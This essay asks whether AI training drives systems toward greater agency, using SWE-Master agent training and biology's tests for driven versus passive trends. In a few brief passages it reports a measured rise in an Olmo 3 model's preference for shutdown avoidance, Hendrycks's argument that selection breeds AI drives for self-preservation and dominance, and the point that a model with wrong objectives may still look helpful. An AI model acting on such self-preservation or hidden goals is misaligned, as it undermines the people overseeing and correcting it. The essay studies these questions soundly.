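# Does Training Push AI Systems Toward Agency, or Only Allow It?

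## What it would mean for training to push systems toward agency

In artificial intelligence, agency is the degree to which a system selects its actions for their expected effect on outcomes, over many steps and in varied conditions. A thermostat has almost none, while a program that receives a bug report, finds the fault in an unfamiliar codebase, repairs it and checks the repair has much more. AI systems have become much more agentic during the 2020s, and two explanations fit this change. Training may push systems toward agency, so that most would gain more of it regardless of how much they started with. Alternatively, the early language models may have had so little agency that almost any change would have increased it.

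Biologists face the same choice when they explain trends in body size and complexity over the history of life, and they have tests to help them decide. No published study appears to have applied those tests to the agency of AI systems, so anyone who uses the biologists' terms for AI is reasoning by analogy.

### From text predictor to software agent

A language model is first trained to output probabilities for what comes next in a passage. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) published a full method for turning such a model into a software agent. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for writing code, that had already been trained to follow instructions. This starting model resolved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects.

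The agent's model reads the issue, writes some reasoning and a command, and receives the computer's output, such as a list of files or an error message. It keeps writing commands, with the whole history in view, until it submits a patch or uses up its 150 turns. A task counts as resolved only if the repaired code passes every test in its test suite.

Song and colleagues first had two stronger models attempt thousands of such tasks, filtered the records of successful attempts, and trained the Qwen model to imitate them. That raised its score to 57.8%. They then had the model practice on live tasks and rewarded it when the tests passed, which raised the score to 61.4%. The number of turns per attempt rose gradually during practice. They suggest this was probably because the model was exploring and checking its work more.

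The rise from 6.2% in this one lineage doesn't show that training pushed the model toward agency, because we would expect a rise whether training pushes systems toward agency or only allows it. The starting score was so close to zero that any large change in behavior on this test had to show up as an increase. Most of the gain came from imitating records that already contained the multi-step behavior, because the researchers had collected them for that purpose. Some of the gain may not come from training at all. The 6.2% figure was measured with a different software wrapper from the one Song and colleagues used, and *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the same starting model at 7.0% in one earlier project and 14.3% in another, before either project had trained it.

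### Agency and its parts

Goal-directedness, the measurable core of agency, is how well steering toward some outcome explains a system's behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) uses the standard example of a mouse in a maze. The mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing for getting to the cheese" predicts its movements well. Goal-directedness is lowest when the mouse moves at random and highest when it always takes the uniquely best step. The paper questions whether such a definition can settle which goal a system has, and the same concern applies to AI. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a system with the wrong objective may still look helpful, because helpful behavior serves many objectives. A system's resolve rate on SWE-bench is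 therefore much stronger evidence of how competently it steers than of what it steers toward.

Long-horizon planning means choosing present actions to get results many steps later. For example, a software agent plans this way when it writes a test that reproduces a bug before changing the faulty code, so that it can confirm the repair thirty commands later.

These properties all come in degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system may have to varying degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. On their account, a sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place to anchor already has a low agential profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*,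 use four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. One of these, efficacy, is the power to affect an environment that matters to people. They rate four systems as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
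| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they show why "more agentic" can be ambiguous. The Waymo car ranks above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but below it on generality, so a trend could be real on one dimension and absent on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that a single model's profile can vary hugely with the software tools around it, which developers call scaffolding. Scaffolding can raise a system's agency without any change to the model, so isolating the effect of training requires holding the scaffolding fixed.

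### How training applies pressure

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network. Training adjusts these weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in general terms, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents them in full for one open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

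Pre-training comes first, takes most of the computing power, and produces a base model. The model predicts the next fragment of text across a large collection, up to 5.9 trillion fragments for Olmo 3. After each batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable.

Supervised fine-tuning continues in the same way on a smaller set of examples of the desired behavior, such as good answers or records of successful software agents. The model learns to produce more text like the examples.

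In preference training, people or other models mark which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. Olmo 3 uses a version called direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model's weights directly from these pairs.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training rewards the good ones. When an automatic check supplies the reward, such as running tests on code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

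Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, and these checkpoints let other researchers test the same model at several stages. Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs for the Olmo 3 family. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three lines of training from a single Olmo 3 base model, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that used reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning on examples. Even a base model may not be a clean baseline, however, because Ettinger and colleagues mixed instructions and reasoning traces into a late part of base training to prepare the model for later training.

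All of these stages exert optimization pressure, the tendency of a training process to keep changes that raise a score and discard those that lower it. The arithmetic is easiest to see in reinforcement learning. In SWE-Master the model makes four attempts at each task. In the basic scheme an attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 if it does not, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average of the others in the group of *G* attempts:

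$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose one attempt of the four passes. Its advantage *A* is 1 − 0 = 1, and each failed attempt gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The update makes the text of the successful attempt more probable and the text of the failures less so. The formula has no term for planning, so planning becomes more probable only if attempts that involve it pass more often than attempts that do not. If all four attempts pass, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0 and the task does not push the system in any direction.

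### Driven trends, passive trends, and pressure that stops

In a driven trend, most lineages tend to change in the same direction, wherever they start. If AI agency shows a driven trend, further training should usually make a model better at planning, even if it already plans well.

In a passive trend, a trait's average rises because lineages spread away from a lower bound, the least value the trait can take. Away from that bound, they have no shared tendency to rise. If a crowd starts against a wall and wanders at random, its average distance from the wall grows, even though a person in the middle of the room is as likely to step toward the wall as away from it. Text predictors with next to no agency would be like the crowd at the wall.

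Neither picture covers the case where the algebra gives zero. Pressure may raise agency to the level that the training tasks require and then hold it there, or even lower it, since extra steps take time and money. SWE-Master provides a small example. Early in reinforcement learning, about a fifth of the attempts ran out of turns or text, often because the model kept writing and revising tests without ever submitting. Song and colleagues responded by grading whatever patch existed at the cutoff and giving it half the normal reward, so persistence helped only up to the limit. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured how often a model in one Olmo 3 lineage favored instrumental behavior, meaning action useful for many different goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The rate rose from 25% after fine-tuning to 46% early in RLVR, then fell below its starting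 level by the final checkpoint. This result covers one model and 76 test items, and instrumental behavior is only part of agency, but comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the rise.

### A directed process and a directed product

Directed training doesn't necessarily make the trained system more directed. Every update is designed to improve a score, whether the system is a spam filter or a software agent, but the trained spam filter still only sorts mail.

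Evolutionary biology has a version of this distinction. The biologist Daniel McShea holds that most large-scale evolutionary trends, if they occurred as proposed, would count as goal-directed. On his view, known as field theory, goal-directed things show persistence (returning to a path after a disturbance) and plasticity (finding the path from many starting points). They do so because something larger guides them, as the sound of a ship guides a homing torpedo. The white-throated rail, for example, colonized the island of Aldabra and lost the power of flight, probably because the island had no predators. The sea then covered the island and the flightless birds died out. When the land re-emerged, rails from Madagascar colonized it again and also lost flight. The lineage reached flightlessness both times without any bird having to aim for it.

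McShea's claim is about the process, and it does not settle whether a trend is driven or passive. He counts even a passive trend as goal-directed if the lower bound is physical, such as a limit on how small a bird can be and still function. So even if AI training is goal-directed in this sense, we cannot conclude anything from that about the agency of the systems it produces.

### Weights, developers and markets

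*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls weight updates the most salient selection pressure in developing today's strongest systems, and adds that developers and users also discard some systems and replace them with others.

Developers decide which checkpoints to build on, which tasks to train for and which projects to fund. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares this to breeding. In its account, fine-tuning from a parent checkpoint is inheritance, new data and objectives supply variation, and benchmark scores influence which models attract money and use and so have more descendants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will continue to decide which lineages receive computing power, at least at first, even as AI systems do more to design their successors. Researchers disagree about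 how much this resembles natural selection. Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich respond by comparing AI development to domestication, in which breeders with foresight can select for docility. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that such "breeder" scenarios are possible but also describe "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and no one chooses the criteria.

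Markets may push in more than one direction. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proposes that users' demand for complex, multi-step work favors agents over systems that only answer prompts, while the cost of running agents favors those that do the job with less text. The paper calls its biological parallel suggestive rather than predictive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), however, shows experimentally that market selection can change behavior without changing the weights. The experiment used populations of twenty agents that solved arithmetic problems for pay over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose instructions were randomly reworded copies of those of the most profitable agents.

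When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When length cost money and errors were free, the agents' output shrank by about half and accuracy fell to 10%, even though that market did not penalize correct answers. The agents needed written working to get the sum right, so the pressure to shorten output also lowered accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control that removed agents at random. Accuracy still drifted up, from 38% to 67%, and output grew longer. The drift was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was large enough that they could not attribute the increase in length in the market that charged for errors to selection. Without the control, that increase would have looked like an effect of the market. Arithmetic is a long way from agency, but anyone who watches AI agents improve without an unselected group for comparison could make the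 same mistake.

### What turns on the answer

In a driven trend, most lineages gain agency under ordinary training, whatever their starting level, so a developer who trains today's most agentic model further should expect a more agentic one. A passive trend gives no reason to expect this of any particular model. The highest level of agency may still rise as the spread among systems widens, even if the typical descendant of a highly agentic model is no more agentic than its parent.

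If training pushes systems only until they are agentic enough for their tasks, agency would rise to that level and stay there until someone set harder tasks. Developers have been setting longer and harder ones, so the record would look much the same as if training always pushed toward more agency. The trend would then come from the choice of tasks rather than anything inherent in the weight updates, and anyone who wanted less agentic systems would change the tasks. Where the push comes from customers, one developer's restraint would probably do little, because buyers could go elsewhere.

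## How biologists tell driven trends from passive ones

Animal lineages often evolve larger bodies over geological time, a pattern that biologists call Cope's rule after the nineteenth-century paleontologist Edward Cope. One explanation is that being larger is an advantage. *Evolutionary Trends* (Gregory, 2008) lists benefits such as better defense against predators, more success in competing for mates, and longer lives.

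In 1973 Steven Stanley explained how the average body size in a group of animals could rise even if being larger gave no advantage. If the group starts with one species near the smallest size that works for that kind of animal, its range of sizes can widen only upward as it splits into more species, which raises the average. Stephen Jay Gould later made the idea famous by comparing it to a drunkard's walk beside a wall. His 1996 book *Full House* applied it to the complexity of life as a whole, which began about as simple as life can be.

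Daniel McShea gave driven and passive trends their standard definitions in 1994, distinguishing them by how widely a bias acts. In a driven trend, the bias acts "throughout the space in which diversification occurs" (McShea, quoted in Mix, 2022, *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*). A passive trend needs only a boundary, or some other unevenness in a limited region, that blocks change in one direction.

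McShea used primate intelligence to show why the difference matters. If its rise was passive, most species at the high end, including ours, would be "just as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it."

### A worked example

In a simple model, a large group of lineages all start at 0, the lowest possible value on some scale such as size or complexity. Each lineage takes 100 steps, and each step moves it up or down by one unit, except that a downward step from 0 leaves it at 0. Steps up and down are equally likely in the passive version, while 60% of steps go up in the driven version.

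McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, used a richer computer model of the same kind, in which lineages could also split into new species or go extinct. Without those two features, we can calculate the results exactly. With even odds, let *S* be the position after 100 steps of a walk that has no lower bound. The average position of the bounded lineages is then

$$E|S| - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - P(S=0)\bigr) = 7.96 - 0.46 = 7.5$$

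The average would have stayed at 0 without the bound, so the bound accounts for the entire rise. When 60% of steps go upward, the bias alone would raise the average to 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 20. The bound adds about 2 more, for an average near 22.

| After 100 steps | Even odds | 60% upward steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | 7.5 | 22 |
| Share of lineages at 0 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Upper edge of the lowest twentieth | 0 | about 7 |
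| Skewness of the whole group | about 1 | about 0.15 |

The average rises in both driven and passive trends, so biologists can't use it to distinguish them. Their three main tests use other features of the record.

### Has the minimum moved?

The simplest test is whether the lowest values have risen along with the average. A bias that acts everywhere should raise them too, while a passive trend should leave them near the bound. In the example, the lowest twentieth of lineages stays at 0 when steps up and down are equally likely, and rises to about 7 when 60% of steps are upward.

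Looking at the lowest twentieth helps because the single lowest lineage can mislead. Even in the driven version, 0.2% of lineages end at 0, so a group of 1,000 would probably include one or two still at the bound, which would make the trend look passive.

McShea calls the test lopsided for a similar reason. A stable minimum fits either kind of trend, since a weak drive may not move it, while a rising one suggests a driven trend only if the number of species is growing. Suppose a disaster wipes out all but 20 lineages of the passive group at random. The chance that none of the survivors is at 0 is 0.92 to the power of 20, or about 19%, and in that case the disaster would have raised the minimum without any drive.

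The minimum can also rise without any lineage tending to become more complex, if the simplest groups happen to go extinct while new, more complex ones appear. Gregory points out that only comparisons between ancestors and descendants can distinguish this from a driven trend.

### Skew in groups far from the bound

A distribution has positive skew when it has a long tail of high values. The passive example is strongly skewed because many lineages are near 0 while a few have much higher values. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, and a subclade is a clade within a larger one. In McShea's subclade test, biologists check whether the same skew appears within subclades that are well away from the bound. The distributions within these subclades should be roughly symmetric if the bound causes the skew, but skewed as well if a drive acts on every lineage.

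A lineage in our example that has reached 30 might give rise to many descendants, each of which takes 20 further steps. None can reach 0 in that time, so with even odds their positions form a symmetric distribution around 30. Its skewness is 0, as the test predicts for a passive trend.

With 60% upward steps, the subclade's average rises to 34, but its skewness is −0.09, and the test fails to detect the drive. Every lineage here moves up or down by the same amount at each step, so the bias shifts the subclade upward without stretching its upper tail. The test works better when the drive consists of occasional jumps. If each lineage had a one-in-ten chance of rising at each step and never fell, the skewness after 20 steps would be about 0.6. Gregory warns that the test applies only to skewed distributions and may be inconclusive even then.

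The subclade must also consist of relatives. If we instead took every lineage in the passive group that is now above 15, we would get a slice of the long tail, which is skewed whatever its cause.

Many real trends may be partly driven and partly passive. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, extended the subclade test to estimate how much of each is present. The method splits the total skew of a clade into three parts, which correspond to the three terms on the right of this identity:

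$$\sum_{g}\sum_{x \in g}(x-\bar{x})^3 = \sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})^3 + \sum_g\sum_{x \in g}(x-\bar{x}_g)^3 + 3\sum_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})\sum_{x \in g}(x-\bar{x}_g)^2$$

Here *x* is the value for one species, *x̄* is the average for the whole clade, and *x̄*<sub>g</sub> is the average for subclade *g*, which has *n*<sub>g</sub> species. The first term on the right is skew between the subclades' averages. The second is skew within the subclades, which counts as the driven portion under the subclade test. The third is positive when subclades with higher averages are more varied.

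Wang classifies that third term as a new type of passive trend. Suppose one subclade has species of sizes 4, 5 and 6, and another has species of sizes 5, 10 and 15. Each subclade is symmetric, so the second term is 0. The subclade averages, 5 and 10, are equally far from the overall average of 7.5, so the first term is also 0. The total is 360, all from the third term. The six species together have a long upper tail only because the larger-bodied subclade is more spread out.

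Wang applied the method to the sizes of fossil rodents and the muscle geometry of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals. But the driven portion depends on skew within subclades, so the method should miss the kind of drive that the subclade test missed in the 60/40 example.

### Comparing ancestors with descendants

Gregory calls the third test the most powerful. Biologists compare many ancestors with their descendants and count how often the descendant has the higher value. Increases should outnumber decreases if the trend is driven, but the two should be about equally common away from the bound if it is passive.

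The results depend heavily on the starting point of each pair. Compared with their ancestor at 0, 92% of the lineages in the passive example have increased, 8% are unchanged, and none has decreased. This reflects only that they started at the bound, and is not evidence of a drive. Among lineages at 30, away from the bound, 50% increase at the next step in the passive version and 60% in the driven one.

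Researchers leave out pairs near the bound so that it doesn't distort the count. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* reports that McShea recommends using only pairs in which both the ancestor and the descendant are above the average. This rule slightly biases the count toward increases, because it discards pairs that fell from just above the average to just below it but keeps pairs that rose from the same starting point. In the passive example, about 54% of the remaining one-step pairs would be increases, even though increases and decreases are equally likely. Filtering by the ancestor alone would avoid this bias.

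How many pairs are enough? Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a 60/40 bias, using a two-sided test that wrongly reports a bias 5% of the time when there is none. The usual formula gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}\right)^2}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 194$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these values, we would need about 190 independent pairs. Two descendants that inherited the same change from a shared ancestor count as only one piece of evidence about it.

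Fossil studies often have far fewer independent pairs. *Body Size Reductions in Nonmammalian Eutheriodont Therapsids* counted 9 increases and 25 decreases in skull length along the branches of the family tree of therocephalians, extinct relatives of the mammals. With 34 independent pairs, a test would miss a 60/40 bias about six times out of seven. The split in this count is much more lopsided than 60/40. If the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

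The average change was a decrease of only about 0.6% per branch, because a few large increases nearly made up for the many small decreases. The method of estimating ancestors may have contributed to this pattern. Most ancestors can't be measured directly, so the study estimated their values by making the squared changes along the tree as small as possible. This tends to place ancestors near the average of their relatives, so a few unusually large species can make most of the other branches look like decreases. I would therefore be cautious about reading the 25 decreases as a shared tendency to shrink.

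### Horses, sea animals and backbones

According to Bruce MacFadden's work on horse fossils, which Gregory summarizes, horses weighed roughly 10 to 50 kilograms from 55 to 20 million years ago and changed little in size. After that, some lineages grew, including the one that led to the modern genus *Equus*, while others stayed the same or shrank. The average rose mainly because the range of sizes widened, which is much closer to a passive trend than to a driven one. Museums and textbooks long presented the horse as a clear case of steady growth, but hardly anyone would have noticed a trend if the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had survived instead of *Equus*.

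In Swarthmore College's *Life in the Sea Is Getting Bigger All the Time*, Wang, who worked on the study, reports that the average body size of sea animals grew too much over the history of animal life to be explained by neutral drift, a simple passive process. But most of the growth came from groups of already large animals producing more species, rather than from small animals getting bigger. For example, 10 species of size 1 and 10 of size 10 have an average size of 5.5. If the number of large species grows to 30 and the number of small species stays the same, the average rises to 7.75, although no lineage has changed size.

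Whether that is a driven trend depends on the definition. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that McShea's term excludes trends caused by differences in how often groups split or go extinct. Other biologists use the broader term "active trend," which includes them. The sea animals show a real bias toward large size, but most of that bias doesn't come from individual lineages tending to grow.

Clearer support for a driven trend comes from animals whose bodies repeat similar parts. In *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, Li, Brinkworth and colleagues (2023) studied the backbones of 1,136 living mammal species. They measured complexity by how many vertebrae each region of the backbone has and how evenly the regions share them. Using ancestor-descendant comparisons and a split of the skewness like Wang's, they found strong evidence of a trend toward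 greater complexity, in which increases tended to lead to further increases in descendants. They report that the only earlier support for a driven trend in complexity came from a broad study of crustaceans, which counted the pairs of limbs that did each kind of job. *Early evolvability in arthropod tagmosis exemplified by a new radiodont* finds that body segments have clearly become more differentiated in arthropods, the larger group that includes crustaceans, insects and spiders, but that the origin and pace of the trend remain uncertain.

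One weakness of the mammal result is that Li and colleagues estimated the ancestors' backbones from living species. Gregory cautions that such estimates are especially inaccurate when there is a trend and no fossils to check them against.

Other studies of the backbone have reached different conclusions. McShea studied a wider range of vertebrates and found that the minimum complexity had stayed at about the level of fish and that ancestor-descendant pairs showed no bias. Both results suggest a passive trend. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* used fossils of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both a random walk and a long, steady drive. In the best-fitting model, lineages settled around one level of complexity and later shifted to another.

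Biologists often describe such settling with an equation that Mix also discusses:

$$dx = a(\theta - x)\,dt + \sigma\,dB$$

The change in a trait *x* over a short time has two parts. The first pulls the trait toward a preferred level θ. This pull grows with the trait's distance from θ, and *a* sets its strength. The second part adds random variation of size σ. Together they model pressure that stops once the trait reaches θ.

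Pressure toward an intermediate level of a trait can produce any of the three possible results in an ancestor-descendant test. Suppose the chance of an upward step is 60% when the trait is at level 0, 50% at level 20 and 40% at level 40. Ancestor-descendant pairs sampled near 0 would suggest a drive upward, those near 20 no bias, and those near 40 a drive downward. To detect this pattern, researchers have to measure the bias at several levels instead of pooling all the pairs.

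### Weak drives, scale and causes

A weak drive can look like a passive trend for a long time. If 51% of steps in the example went upward, about 6% of lineages would still be at 0 after 100 steps, so the 5th percentile wouldn't have risen. An ancestor-descendant test would need nearly 20,000 independent pairs to detect the bias reliably. But over 10,000 steps, the same bias would raise the average above 200, compared with about 79 if upward and downward steps were equally likely. Failing to find a drive in a short record is therefore poor evidence that none exists.

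The distance between ancestor and descendant also affects the count. If 60% of steps go upward and the rest go downward, 60% of descendants are higher than their ancestors after one step. After 20 steps, 76% are higher, 13% are lower and the rest are level. The drive is the same in both cases, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if their pairs are about equally far apart.

Solow and Wang (2008), in *Some Problems With Assessing Cope's Rule*, identify this as a problem for any version of Cope's rule that refers to the median size of descendants. Versions that refer to the mean have a different problem, because the answer can depend on the scale used to measure size. Suppose a 100-kilogram species gives rise to two species, one of 60 kilograms and one of 150. Their ordinary average is 105 kilograms, an increase. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling and halving count equally,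 their average corresponds to about 95 kilograms, a decrease.

Whether a trend counts as driven or passive can also depend on the size of the group. Gregory notes that a trend can be driven across a whole clade but passive within each of its subclades, for instance if new subclades usually start at higher values than their parents and then spread out from a new lower bound. The reverse can also happen, since half the subclades might be driven upward and half downward, leaving no shared direction in the whole clade. A researcher who asks whether a trend is driven therefore has to specify the lineages and the period.

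Calling a trend passive doesn't mean that it has no cause, or that natural selection played no part. McShea later set out four combinations, which Gregory explains with examples:

| | Selection is the cause | A constraint is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Driven trend | Larger individuals leave more offspring in most lineages | Repeated parts start out alike, so almost any change makes them more different |
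| Passive trend | Selection removes animals that become too simple to survive | An organism cannot have fewer than one cell |

The arthropod limbs mentioned above may belong in the upper right of this table. If an animal's limbs start out nearly identical, random changes will tend to make them differ, and complexity by this measure will rise in most lineages even if it brings no benefit. A driven trend is therefore a reason to look for selection, but it doesn't show that selection favored the trait.

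Strong evidence of direction also doesn't mean that selection was strong. Mix argues that a statistical test of direction measures how confident we can be that something other than chance was involved. A 60/40 bias would give far stronger evidence in 2,000 pairs than in 200, although the bias is the same. Selection may also have acted on a different trait. A trait can spread because its genes sit close to those for a useful trait and are inherited with them.

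Single lineages are also hard to test because random walks often wander far from where they started. Mix describes a strict test by Fred Bookstein that counts a path as directed only if its greatest distance from the start exceeds roughly 6σ√*n*, where *n* is the number of steps and σ is their typical size. For 100 steps of one unit each, that threshold is about 60 units. A lineage with 60% upward steps would usually reach only about 20, so the test would not distinguish it from chance.

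For these reasons, Mix would prefer to ask whether change was consistently biased before asking what force was responsible. Fossils can help answer the first question, but there is no second history of life without selection to compare them with. Computer simulations such as Polyworld, an artificial world of evolving creatures, can provide that comparison.

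## Simulated evolution with natural selection switched off

Unlike a paleontologist, a programmer can rerun evolution with natural selection switched off. The rerun has the same starting population and the same number of births and deaths, but an organism's behavior no longer affects whether it lives or reproduces. Any trend in the rerun must come from something other than selection, such as random drift away from a lower bound.

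Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns made this comparison for the neural networks of simulated animals in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011). They first presented the work in 2008.

### The Polyworld experiment

Polyworld is a flat simulated landscape in which agents look for food, mate and fight. Each agent's neural network receives a row of pixels showing the agent's view. The network controls seven actions: moving, turning, eating, mating, attacking, changing the agent's brightness and adjusting its field of view. Genes set the number of neurons and how densely groups of them connect, while the connection strengths change with experience.

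The program doesn't score the agents. Every action uses energy, and food restores it. Two agents that meet while both are trying to mate produce offspring with a mix of their genes and some mutations. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) describes a world of 90 to 300 agents, with food at opposite ends and two barriers in between. All the founders were identical, and their networks were nearly the simplest the genes allowed. They tended to head toward green, the color of food, but couldn't sustain their numbers, so the population had to adapt or die out.

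The researchers recorded the activity of every neuron over each agent's life and used it to calculate the network's complexity. Their measure is high when neurons depend on one another but still behave differently:

$$C(X) = H(X) - \sum_i H(x_i \mid X - x_i)$$

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the whole network, a measure in bits of how varied its activity is. Each term in the sum is the uncertainty left about one neuron once the activity of all the others is known. Three neurons that switch on and off independently at random have an entropy of 3 bits, but none helps to predict another, so *C* = 3 − 3 = 0. If all three always match, *C* = 1 − 0 = 1. If two switch at random and the third is on only when those two differ, the state of each neuron can be worked out from the other two, and *C* = 2 − 0 = 2. According to Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, the published Polyworld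 figures are this quantity divided by the number of neurons.

For the control, the simulator logged the time of every birth and death in an ordinary run. It then restarted from the same founders and blocked natural births and deaths. At each logged birth time, it bred two randomly chosen agents, and at each logged death time, it removed a random agent. The two runs therefore had the same population size throughout and similar amounts of mutation. Agents in the control still moved and used their networks, but good foragers left no more offspring than bad ones.

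Yaeger and colleagues call the ordinary runs, with selection on, "driven" and the controls, with selection off, "passive." McShea defines these terms by how widely a bias acts, so I will call the runs "selected" and "unselected."

### Ten pairs of runs

Ten pairs of simulations, each with one run under natural selection and one without it, ran for 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. Complexity rose in both groups, but for about the first 4,000 steps it rose significantly faster with selection. It then leveled off in those runs, and the runs without selection caught up at around step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, average complexity was significantly higher without selection, settling at about 0.33, compared with about 0.275 with selection.

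Complexity also leveled off in the unselected runs, but for a different reason. By about step 10,000, mutation had scrambled the genes so much that further scrambling made no difference to the average. Random Polyworld genes produce a complexity of roughly 0.33, which is where these runs settled. A simulator that translated genes into networks differently could level off higher or lower, so the final gap of 0.055 is a poor measure of how strongly selection acted.

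The statistical test was also more lenient than it looks. Yaeger and colleagues counted a difference as significant when the test statistic exceeded 1.833, which gives a 5% false alarm rate only when testing for a difference in one direction. They interpreted differences in both directions, so the rate was about 10% at each time point. However, Williams ran ten new pairs for 15,000 steps, used a two-sided test, and again found that complexity rose significantly faster under selection during the first several thousand steps.

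### A solution that was good enough

Yaeger and colleagues attribute the plateau to a "good enough" solution. The founders were failing, so changes that improved their networks spread quickly. Once agents could feed and reproduce reliably, most further changes were harmful, and selection removed them. This resembles the earlier model of a trait pulled toward a preferred level, except that here the pull came from natural selection in a known environment.

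Williams checked this explanation by comparing how varied each gene was in the selected and unselected populations. For the first few thousand steps, genes were on average more varied under selection, as we would expect if selection favored change. After that they were less varied, which suggests that selection was preserving what already worked.

Much of that preservation had little to do with how the networks were wired. Of the ten genes that varied least under selection, eight had no effect on wiring. The most stable gene set an agent's strength, which multiplies the energy used by every action, and selection had made the agents weak. A population under pressure to perform can therefore adapt largely through traits the researchers are not tracking.

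In three of the ten selected runs, the plateau ended after step 20,000, when complexity jumped again to about the level of the unselected runs. Yaeger and colleagues think a better behavior appeared and the genes for it spread. Yaeger adds that more runs might have made the jump with more time, so some plateaus may have lasted because a rare improvement had not yet appeared.

If agents stop changing when they are good enough, they should change more in a harder world. Williams later compared three increasingly difficult worlds and found that the neural properties that had grown under selection grew more in the harder ones. One of these properties was small-world structure, in which neurons form tight clusters with short paths between them.

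### Complexity is not agency

Neural complexity measures how the activity of neurons is related. A network can score highly on it without having agency, which means selecting actions for their effects. Yaeger showed this by replacing natural selection with a rule that bred the agents with the most complex networks.

| What determined who reproduced | Average complexity | Did agents learn to seek food? |
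|---|---|---|
| Survival and mating | 0.275 | Yes |
| Chance | 0.33 | No |
| Neural complexity | about 0.9 | No |

When complexity was rewarded, most agents ended up turning in tight circles and ignoring food and one another. Yaeger suggests that spinning raised the score because it gave the network varied but orderly visual input. Some agents later moved in more interesting ways but still didn't seek food.

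Foraging is better evidence of goal-directedness. By about step 4,000, most agents in the selected runs lived in the food patches, divided between them roughly in proportion to the food available. The unselected agents never did this. In Williams's runs, food consumption and mating rose under selection but stayed flat or fell slightly without it, even though the paired populations were always the same size. Useful behavior in Polyworld therefore depended on selection in a way that complexity did not. But an agent can do well there by approaching food it can see and trying to mate often, so these results provide very little evidence about long-horizon planning.

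Some complexity may still be necessary for good performance. Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, evolved agents to cross mazes in 126 separate histories of 60,000 generations each. The lowest complexity they found at each level of performance rose as performance improved. Above that minimum, agents that performed equally well could differ greatly in complexity, so a complex network did not necessarily perform well.

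### Matching the control

A badly matched control can reverse the result. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, evolved the body shapes of simulated creatures that had to travel as far as possible over flat ground or blocks of ice. When the researchers chose parents at random instead, bodies became more complex than in any of the selected populations. That would suggest selection for movement held complexity back.

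But individuals rarely lasted long under random choice, whereas good movers could persist for many generations under selection. The creatures in the control had therefore gone through many more rounds of mutation and recombination. Auerbach and Bongard built new controls that matched the number of rounds, and complexity rose much more slowly without selection than with it. Polyworld's control matches births and deaths across the whole population but doesn't fix how many generations separate each agent from the founders, so a smaller mismatch of the same kind could remain.

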